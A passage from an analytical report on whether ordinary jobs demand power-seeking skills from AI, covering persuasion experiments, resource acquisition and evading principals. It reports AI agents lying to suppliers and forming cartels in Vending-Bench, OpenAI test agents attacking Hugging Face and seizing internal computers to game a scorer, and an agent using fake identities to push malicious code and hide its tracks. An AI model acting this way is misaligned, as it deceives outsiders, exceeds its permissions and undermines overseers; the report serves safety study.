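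Earlier in 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI-generated content could influence people as effectively as human-written content in experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders, including professional canvassers, whose ordinary job is to ask strangers for money or support. Their four experiments, first published in June, involved 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

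In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win £1,000. Later, 43 came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

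| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

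The setting favoured AI in some ways. The canvassers had to type to strangers and might do better in person. The participants were paid volunteers, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than signing up for a monthly donation. The researchers also note that experienced salespeople and negotiators might do better than the people they tested.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect among people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

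The results mostly suggest that the AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it made more factual claims, not because it understood people better. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. This restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well. Human persuaders who relied more on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

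The restricted AI still did as well as coached champions, so it probably has at least a fair grasp of what to say to whom. But its lead over people seems to come mainly from how much information it supplies. That may be enough to change a stranger's opinion of a policy for a few hours. It would help less in the negotiation over castings, because the sales manager already knows a great deal about them and the buyer has to find out what he thinks she will pay.

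## Acquiring resources

If a buyer at a pump maker gets 400 castings for €83 each instead of €95, she saves her employer €4,800, but she can't spend any of it herself. An AI system that sought power would need resources it could control later, and it wouldn't get them by negotiating a good price for its employer.

Work can involve resources in four ways:

- using what the employer provides, as when an assembler works with the factory's tools;
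- allocating a budget, as when a manager divides €200,000 between castings and motors;
- obtaining more through exchange that the employer permits, as when a salesperson brings in a €50,000 order;
- obtaining more without permission, as when a manager invents a supplier and pays its invoices.

It also matters who controls the gains afterwards. The salesperson's €50,000 goes into the company's account, and the finance department decides how to use it, whereas the manager who invented a supplier controls the money himself.

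Acquiring resources counts as power-seeking only if the agent controls what it gains and acts without permission. Suppose the purchasing system cheats a supplier out of €10,000 and the money goes to the pump maker. The system has done something wrong, but it has gained no power. If the director gives it money to spend as it likes, it gains power, but with permission, as it would with a higher signing limit.

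Control matters more here than legal ownership. If the system secretly rents a server with company money, the contract is in the company's name, but the system decides what runs on the server. That control also has to last, because a server that the IT department cancels the next day is little use for a plan that takes months.

An agent that keeps its gains can also use them to obtain more. If it starts with K₀, earns a return of r each year and keeps control of a share s of what it earns, then after t years it controls

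K = K₀ × (1 + s × r)^t

A trader who starts with €10 million and earns 8% a year controls about €21.6 million after ten years if her firm lets her reinvest all the profit. If the firm withdraws the profit at the end of each year, she still controls €10 million, although she has traded just as well.

### Who raises money and who keeps it

| Job | What the worker does with resources | Who controls the gains |
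|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Uses drugs and equipment; divides her time between patients | There are usually none |
| Software engineer | Uses servers and asks for more | The employer, though the engineer decides what the servers do each day |
| Purchasing manager | Exchanges a budget for goods | The employer |
| Fundraiser | Persuades donors to give new money | The charity |
| Trader | Turns the firm's capital into more capital | The firm, apart from a bonus |
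| Founder | Raises capital and reinvests profits | Largely the founder, within limits that investors set |

A software engineer might routinely request 20 servers, and somebody else decides whether to approve the request. If an AI system makes the same request and it is approved, the AI gets day-to-day control of the servers, which are unusually useful to it because it could run copies of itself on them. But the job doesn't require getting servers that nobody approved.

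Of fundraisers, traders and founders, a founder comes closest to doing what a power-seeking system would do, because she persuades strangers to give her money and then directs it for years. She does so with the investors' consent, though, and they can sometimes remove her. A fundraiser also has to obtain new money but hands it over at once, while a trader has to make money grow but works with funds that the firm can take away at short notice.

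Many more people spend resources than raise them. The United States has more than 3 million registered nurses and only about 100,000 professional fundraisers. Sales jobs make up a little under a tenth of American employment, but many of those workers only serve customers who come into a shop. About one American worker in ten is self-employed. That is a generous upper limit on the share of workers who keep and reinvest what their work brings in, because it includes plasterers and taxi drivers who spend nearly all their earnings on rent and food.

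A job doesn't require skill at acquiring resources for later use just because it pays a wage, as almost every job does. A nurse may save for 20 years and buy a flat, but nursing doesn't require any skill at saving or investing, and an AI system that did her job would normally get no wage to save.

### From permitted to unpermitted acquisition

Much of what a worker learns by obtaining resources with permission would also help them obtain resources without permission. Renting a server involves comparing offers, filling in a form and paying, whether or not the director has approved it. A fundraiser who knows what persuades donors to give could use that knowledge to collect for a charity that doesn't exist.

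Research on fraud partly supports this. *Occupational Fraud*, a 2024 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 1,921 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Most of the culprits had no earlier fraud conviction, so many probably relied on what they had learned in ordinary jobs. The median loss was $60,000 for frauds by ordinary employees and $500,000 for frauds by owners or executives. Executives may be better at fraud, but they also have access to more money and fewer people checking on them. The report covers only discovered frauds, so it is poor evidence about what it takes to get away with one.

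Acquiring resources without permission requires some further skills. A dishonest buyer has to make the accounts look right for as long as auditors keep checking them, and put the stolen money somewhere her employer can't reach. She can't go to court if an accomplice withholds her share. She also has to be more reliable than an honest buyer, because a single odd invoice may expose the fraud, while an honest buyer who orders the wrong alloy can apologise and send it back.

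An employer also provides much of what makes its workers successful. A foundry will deliver €33,000 worth of castings to a pump maker and wait 60 days for payment because it knows the company and could sue it. If the pump maker's purchasing manager resigned and placed the same order as a private person, the foundry would probably want the money first. An AI system without an employer would be in an even worse position, because it can't own property or sign a contract in its own name.

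Skill at acquiring resources with permission would therefore probably help an AI most if it stayed inside a company and misused accounts it already had. That skill would help much less if the AI tried to support itself outside the company.

### A vending machine for a year

Some of the most detailed experiments on whether AI can make money come from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety partly by having AI agents run small businesses. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent works for a fictional company that gives it $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent's goal is to have as much money as possible after one simulated year.

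The agent searches for wholesalers, orders from them by email, moves goods from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten consecutive days. Some suppliers overcharge or use bait-and-switch tactics, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent reinvests its earnings throughout the year, which gives it more control over the money than most employees have.

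Early models sometimes failed in strange ways. In the original Vending-Bench of 2025, a Claude model treated the $2 fee as a cybercrime and tried to report it to the FBI. In the newer version, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before they had agreed on what it was buying, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

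The latest models do much better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results from September 2026. The three models each ran a vending machine alone six times, then competed in four games with their machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Average when the three new models competed | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – | Never lied |
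| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its earlier competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion about 30 times |

Grok 4.3, an older model, ended the year with $35, less than it started with. Small differences between the leading models may be due to chance. Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,074 either way for GPT-6 Astra's average, about as large as its lead over GPT-6 Sol.

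An AI system that supported itself would also have to pay for its own computing. A simulated year costs $104 in fees for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. The balances don't include these fees, but all three models earned many times as much, so they could have covered them, at least in the simulation. The three new models ended with 12% to 27% less money when they competed with rivals than when they ran a machine alone.

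### Lies, cartels and a dependent customer

Some of the models' earnings came from cheating. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a competing supplier by email that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give. The new supplier matched the false price. Apart from the false number, the email was ordinary bargaining, so the model used a skill that purchasing requires to obtain money dishonestly.

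TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals in an earlier competitive round, compared with two for a GPT model and one for a Kimi model. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six games.

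Another Claude model planned to gain influence as well as money. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 planned to turn a rival into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices. This is close to what a power-seeking system would do, although a human wholesaler might make the same plan and consider it good business.

It's unclear how much the cheating helped. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that this model behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, so dishonesty may be an advantage in this business. But it isn't a requirement, since GPT-6 Astra earned more than any other model without lying to anyone.

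The money also went into the fictional company's account, and Andon Labs judged the agents only on that account's final balance. This gave the agents a reason to be ruthless on the company's behalf and no reason to take money from it. Their conduct is good evidence that models can obtain resources by deceiving outsiders, but it doesn't show whether they could divert those resources from an employer and keep them.

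### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the idea with real customers. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

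In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on the newer Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 and had better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London and rarely had a losing week. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers.

Giving Claudius an AI boss helped less. The boss, Seymour Cash, cut the number of discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

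Employees could still trick both agents. One convinced Claudius, without evidence, that his whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* did more damage when they tested the system in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and was ruined after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

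Claudius could obtain money but had trouble keeping it. A power-seeking system would have to do both, because it doesn't control resources that anyone can talk it into giving away. Anthropic suspects that many of the failures came from training the models to be helpful, so Claudius may have given in more from a lack of inclination to refuse than from a lack of ability. Opus 5 gave only $8.54 in refunds, which also suggests that newer models can refuse requests.

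Results from more recent real businesses are mixed. In May, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported that a Stockholm café did well in its first two weeks under an AI agent called Mona. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report that a shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Curiosity about an AI-run café probably brings in some customers at first, so two good weeks are weak evidence that an agent can run one profitably.

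### Contracts, liability and identity

PYMNTS reports that Andon Labs signed the café's lease and then handed the café to the agent, Mona. Claudius had no access to a payment system and had to buy everything through a human. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines with more than $14,000 in total sales, where staff helped the agents with ordering and restocking for a fee. In these businesses, the agents made the commercial decisions, while people provided a legal identity and much of the labour.

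The people behind the shop also took on its legal risks. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree in advance on a fixed price for a large amount of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In the simulation, nobody prosecutes cartels, so an agent can profit from fixing prices without risking a fine.

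An AI system acting alone couldn't rely on an employer's credit with landlords and suppliers, and it would face tougher competition than in the simulation. In Vending-Bench, an agent competes with a few other AI agents that run similar machines, whereas a new shop in San Francisco competes with supermarkets that buy soda by the truckload.

Evaluations of autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, come closer to testing what a system could obtain without an employer. Grey and Segerie reported that by 2025 models could set up rented cloud servers but failed identity checks. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) tests several abilities, including obtaining resources. With up to ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but in only 9 when the researchers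 used the hardest version of each.

Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative because the two studies they reviewed have conflicting results. Both studies cover models from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible research may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. For example, researchers can't let a model try to defraud a real bank.

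A system could avoid identity checks by breaking into someone else's computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

A system that already works for a company may not need to pass an identity check or break in to get a server. The pump maker probably passed its cloud provider's checks years ago and pays a monthly bill. If the purchasing system can place orders on that account, it could add a server using skills its job already requires. Keeping the server would be harder, because the director would see the bill at the end of the month.

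## Evading interference

If the pump maker's director sees the bill for a secretly rented server, she can cancel the server and take away the purchasing system's right to place orders. But many other things can stop a purchasing system from working, and most don't involve her.

Some interference is accidental, such as when a supplier's website is down, last year's price file is missing, or a lorry breaks down on the motorway. Outsiders also interfere for their own reasons, such as when a rival buys up the castings or a fraudster sends a false invoice. The principal, here the director, can also interfere by rejecting an order, changing the system's instructions, or switching it off.

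Faults, attacks and deliberate restrictions can look alike at first. An "access denied" message may mean that the server has a fault, that an attacker has changed the password, or that the director doesn't want the system to have access to the payroll. A good worker finds out which before acting.

### What jobs ask for

Nearly all skilled work requires people to persist when something breaks. An electrician traces the cables when the wiring doesn't match the drawings, a nurse fetches another infusion pump when one fails, and a programmer finds a different version of a package that no longer installs. An AI system that gave up at every missing file wouldn't be worth using. But knowing when to stop is part of the same skill. An electrician who can't get a part today tells the customer and comes back later instead of taking one from the house next door.

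Fewer jobs require dealing with opponents. A security analyst has to keep out intruders who change their methods, and a litigator has to obtain documents the other side would rather withhold. A salesperson has to keep customers whom a competitor is trying to win. Soldiers need this ability most, because the enemy jams their radios, lays false trails and tries to kill them. Much of what these people learn would also work against an employer. They learn to hide a plan, guess what the other side is watching, and keep a second route ready in case someone blocks the first.

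Armies need officers who can evade an enemy, but they are also stricter about obedience than almost any other employer. An officer who has spent weeks slipping past enemy patrols must still turn back when ordered to withdraw. Most do, so a person can be very good at evading an enemy without evading their own commanders. Military coups show that officers can use the same skill against their own side if they choose to.

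Almost no job description lists the ability to evade one's own principal, and O*NET has no item for it. The closest job may be penetration tester, someone a company pays to break into its own computers. The tester has to defeat the client's defences, sometimes without the client's staff noticing, which takes nearly all the skill that evading a principal would. But the tester may not use that skill against the client's wishes. The client agrees in writing which systems the tester may attack, and can call off the test with a phone call.

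### Whistleblowers, auditors, judges and nurses

Some people do their jobs well by resisting the people above them. In 2002, Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the American telephone company WorldCom, was investigating suspicious accounting entries when the chief financial officer asked her to postpone the audit. Her team carried on, often at night and without telling him, and she took the findings to the board's audit committee. WorldCom then admitted that it had wrongly accounted for more than $3.8 billion in expenses.

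Cooper hid her work from the chief financial officer, who had authority over her, so that she could inform the people above him. She was still working for her principal, the company, because its board had more authority to speak for it than he did. Whistleblowers who go to a newspaper are a harder case, because they may be acting against everyone in charge. The public may be glad that they can do this, but companies don't hire people for it, and most employees never need to.

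External auditors and judges need independence, but they rarely have to evade anyone to get it. An auditor can refuse to approve a client's accounts because the law gives her that right. An American president can't dismiss a federal judge for ruling against the government, so the judge doesn't need to hide her decision or plot to keep her seat. If a higher court overturns the ruling, she has to accept it.

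Employees who work around bad rules are the best counterexample, because there are so many of them. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel et al., 2008) documents 15 types of workaround in hospitals where nurses had to scan a patient's wristband and a drug's label before giving the drug. It lists 31 causes, including smudged labels, flat batteries and poor wireless connections. In many of these cases, a fault had made the rule hard to follow, so the nurses were working around a broken tool and their employer's control at the same time.

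In a work-to-rule, staff protest by following every rule exactly, which can badly slow the service they provide. This suggests that many jobs can't be done acceptably without sometimes bending the rules. But managers usually know about these shortcuts and prefer them to the delays. One way to tell such a shortcut from evasion is to ask whether the worker would take it with the manager watching. A nurse might well skip a scan in front of her ward manager if the scanner's battery was flat and the patient was in pain, but she wouldn't steal morphine while the manager was watching.

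Ordinary work therefore seems to require some judgement about when a rule has stopped serving its purpose, but rarely requires hiding the result from the employer. Such judgement can go wrong, especially when the worker badly wants to finish the job.

### The overseer as an obstacle

An AI system might acquire the ability to evade employers while learning to do other things, even if employers don't ask for it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, caution that this doesn't mean every capable AI must resist intervention.

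Applied to work, the argument has five premises.

1. A system that is good at a job keeps looking for ways round whatever blocks the result.
2. A correction or a stop order can block the result.
3. The system can recognise this.
4. The skills that get it past faults and opponents also work on its overseer.
5. The system has no reason to treat its overseer differently from other obstacles.

The first four premises support the conclusion that the system could evade its overseer. The fifth is needed only to conclude that it would do so.

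The first premise is roughly true of skilled work, and the case for it is strongest for long projects whose steps nobody can list beforehand. But the electrician who comes back on Thursday is also good at his job. Good workers look for ways around an obstacle within limits, which the premise leaves out.

Whether a stop order blocks the result depends on what the system is trying to do. If its goal is to have 400 castings in the warehouse by September, a stop order gets in the way. If its goal is to buy what the director wants, a stop order tells it something about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell worked this out mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let *U* be the value to a person of what a robot plans to do, which the robot doesn't know for certain. The robot has three options:

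Act at once: E[U]

Switch itself off: 0

Let the person decide: E[max(U, 0)]

E stands for the expected value. The third line follows because a person who knows *U* will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad. This option is never worse than the other two. Suppose the purchasing system estimates that an order has an 80% chance of gaining the company €10,000 and a 20% chance of losing it €20,000, because a contract may have been cancelled, which the director would know. Ordering at once is worth 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 20,000 = €4,000 on average. Giving the director a chance to veto the order is worth 0.8 × 10,000 = €8,000. So a system whose goal is to make the company money has a reason to leave her veto alone. That reason disappears if the system is certain that the order is good, and the system may have a reason to avoid her veto if she often blocks good orders.

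The third premise requires the system to understand its own situation, including that someone can switch it off. General language models usually meet this requirement. But a system that spends two minutes on each translation has little reason to think about shutdown, because it will probably finish before anyone interferes.

The fourth premise is weaker when the obstacle is a fault than when it is an opponent. Unlike a broken printer, the director can watch how the system responds and change her tactics. She also controls the system's permissions and can read its records. A system that has learned only to cope with missing files would be poorly prepared for her, but the penetration tester's job suggests that one trained to outwit attackers or break into computers would be much better prepared. The director might even be an easier target than an outside opponent, because she trusts the system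 and isn't expecting an attack.

The fifth premise is false of most human workers, who learn to treat instructions differently from obstacles. A builder who finds the site gate jammed will force it open. If he finds a safety inspector's notice ordering work to stop, he will go home, although removing the notice would be much easier than forcing the gate. AI systems can presumably learn this difference too. But they have to keep to it when a task is hard and an instruction prevents them from completing it, and several failed to do so in the summer of 2026.

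### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began internal tests of how well its models could exploit software flaws. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart from each other and mostly off the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

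*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded that the attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the test. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and some of the tasks were impossible. The agents soon worked out the data by another method, but believed that an automatic scorer would reject answers obtained this way. Many attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

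The investigators used an AI model to look for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
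| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled each agent with one main motive. For about 60 agents it was understanding the scorer, and for about 30 it was finding solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the overall pattern fits the agents' messages.

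It also fits which agents got involved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. They were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only whether the answer was right, so many of them could have passed days earlier by submitting the answer they already had.

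Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader suggested a simpler explanation in reply, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that hiding information or influencing the evaluator helped.

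The reader's explanation is probably right, but it doesn't rule out power-seeking. Access to other people's computers is widely useful, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to have it, so gaining it fits Carlsmith's definition. Two-thirds of the agents in the table were interested in shared infrastructure or login details. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access that might help the group. The assigned task explains why they started, much as the need for castings would explain why the purchasing system rented a server.

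On the other hand, many agents gave little weight to their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their task or end their run, because the results would help the others. One agreed when another agent asked if it would accept "permadeath". Russell's coffee robot would protect itself because nobody else could fetch the coffee, but an agent that shares a goal with a thousand others has less reason to do so. This behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what a system working alone would do.

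The agents also knew they were exceeding their instructions. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active in the group joined anyway. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. So the agents could tell a limit from a fault and occasionally respected limits, but most went ahead when a limit kept them from a better score.

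The agents made less effort to hide from people. At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators studied showed an interest in altering those records, but in the cases the investigators saw, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They didn't alert any humans either, and the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. This looks more like the nurse with the flat battery than like an embezzler, although a hospital might forgive the nurse, while neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face would have approved of what the agents did.

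There is least evidence about how the agents treated their own principal. Between 13 and 19 July, after the main attack, agents turned to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a group of research computers. The independent investigation didn't cover those days or examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It therefore gives good evidence that the agents would ignore their principal's limits to pass a test, but little about whether they would have resisted an attempt to stop them.

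In later experiments, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into surrounding systems during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. These changes presumably left the model with most of its hacking skill but made it much less likely to use that skill outside the task. The measurement is OpenAI's own, and a company that runs millions of agents may still have many incidents after a hundredfold reduction.

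### Two weeks later in Britain

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, had a smaller incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 attempts by seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 attempts (about a fifth). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt.

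In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, where anyone can propose changes. It used several invented online identities to press the person in charge to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The person in charge refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

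According to AISI, the agent did this because it was trying to solve the challenge. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. As at OpenAI, hopeless tasks were part of the problem, because faulty instructions led some agents to believe that they couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. But in other attempts, an agent behaved similarly even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. So an employer couldn't prevent all such behaviour by making every task possible.

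The British incident involved less defiance of the principal than the OpenAI incident. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and hadn't told them to leave real people alone. No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and when it thought they were part of the exercise. Staff ended every attempt within an hour of the first alert, so nobody learned how the agent would have responded to an order to stop.

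The incident is better evidence of how the agent handles opponents. It anticipated objections, covered its tracks and had a fallback ready. Litigators and security analysts need these skills, which would also help a purchasing system hide a server bill. The agent wasn't yet good enough at them to get past one careful volunteer, although AISI considered the margin narrow in several cases. A director who approves 50 orders a day might be less careful than that volunteer.

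### A model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision alone is weak evidence that the model was seeking power, because a model could exceed its scope to finish a task, as the agents did in July, or to collect access for later use. The decision is also a reason not to rely on one good result, since the earlier GPT-6 Astra had never gone beyond its authorised target in the test that OpenAI published.

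The decision is better evidence about what companies want from AI workers. If evading the principal were useful in ordinary jobs, a developer would have less reason to hold back a model for overstepping its authority. After the July incident, OpenAI said it was training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. The pump maker would want this too, because if no foundry can deliver 400 castings by September, the director needs to know in May, while she can still change the production plan.

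## Managers, salespeople, engineers and researchers compared

A purchasing director who learns in May that no foundry can deliver has to change her plans for the summer. She decides which pumps to build first, persuades a customer to wait, and asks the board for money to pay a more expensive supplier. This takes planning, an understanding of who controls what, a sense of how people will react, and some skill at getting money. The company's bookkeeper, who records the new invoices the same way he recorded the old ones, needs very little of any of these.

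The table shows which abilities each of six jobs requires and which only help. The last column covers only the worker's own principal, because nearly every skilled worker has to cope with faults and delays.

| Job | Agentic planning | Understanding how power works | Modelling other agents | Acquiring resources | Evading the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General manager | Required | Required | Required | Advantage | Rarely needed |
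| Sales representative | Advantage | Advantage | Required | Required | Rarely needed |
| Software or mechanical engineer | Required | Rarely needed | Advantage | Rarely needed | Rarely needed |
| Research scientist | Required | Rarely needed | Advantage | Advantage | Rarely needed |
| Translator | Rarely needed | Advantage | Advantage | Rarely needed | Rarely needed |
| Bookkeeper | Rarely needed | Rarely needed | Rarely needed | Rarely needed | Rarely needed |

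These marks are judgements, and O*NET's ratings of human workers are only a partial check on them. The ratings correspond most closely to the ability to model other agents. O*NET lists persuasion and negotiation among the most important skills for sales representatives, but for bookkeepers it rates arithmetic and careful reading well above negotiation.

The ratings measure planning less well. O*NET rates organising and prioritising work as important in most office jobs, including bookkeeping. But a bookkeeper's plan is much the same every month, and a checklist could replace most of it. An engineer who has to find out why a new pump leaks needs to work out a new plan.

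The table marks understanding power and understanding other people's motives as rarely needed for bookkeepers. A bookkeeper who spots a fraudulent invoice uses some of both, but a rule to phone the director before paying any new account would catch most such invoices.

### A manager's week

The general manager of the pump factory might spend Monday on late orders and Tuesday with two department heads who want the same new machine. On Wednesday she visits the largest customer, on Thursday she interviews a foreman, and on Friday she drafts next year's budget. Planning is most obvious in the budget, but Tuesday's and Thursday's work probably involves it too. She probably wants the foreman for a production line she hopes to open in the autumn, and whichever department gets the machine will have more say over that line.

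The best evidence on how managers spend their time concerns chief executives. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020), by Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, uses week-long diaries of 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries. Interviewers phoned the executives or their assistants every day and recorded activities in 15-minute blocks. The executives spent about 70% of their working time interacting with other people, and much of the rest travelling and preparing for these interactions.

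Bandiera and colleagues then used a computer program to sort the diaries by pattern and found two styles. Executives they call "leaders" spent more time with other senior people and brought several departments together. Those they call "managers" spent more time one-to-one with people in production. Firms run by leaders were more productive on average, but the difference appeared only about three years after the executive arrived. Some firms may be better off with a "manager", so the result doesn't prove that meeting more senior people makes a company more productive.

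*How CEOs Manage Time* (Porter and Nohria, 2018) followed 27 chief executives, mostly of very large companies, for three months each. The executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week and spent 72% of that time in meetings. They spent about 21% of their time on strategy and 36% reacting to whatever had come up.

The hours managers spend in meetings are weak evidence of what an AI manager would need, since meetings may be partly a human habit. An AI could read every department's reports at once and write to 200 employees in a minute. But two department heads who wanted the same machine would still have reasons to exaggerate how badly they needed it. A manager, human or AI, would have to work out which of them was exaggerating and what the loser would do next, so the job does seem to require modelling other agents.

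There is a strong case that general managers need to understand power, but a weaker one for many other people with "manager" in their title. A general manager decides who may sign contracts, which department controls a budget, and how far to depend on one supplier, while the manager of a sandwich shop mostly follows rules that head office wrote. Chief executives are the most extreme case, so their diaries probably overstate how much of this work an average manager does.

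The ability to acquire resources helps most managers, but they do not need it. The general manager may get a larger budget if she makes a persuasive case to the board, but she can run the factory acceptably on what the board gives her. She would need the ability if the board made her responsible for bringing in revenue or investors.

### Scripted calls and large accounts

A salesperson who phones 80 households a day to offer a loan needs few of the general manager's abilities. The company provides the list of numbers, the script and the price. If a household says no, the salesperson thanks them and dials the next number.

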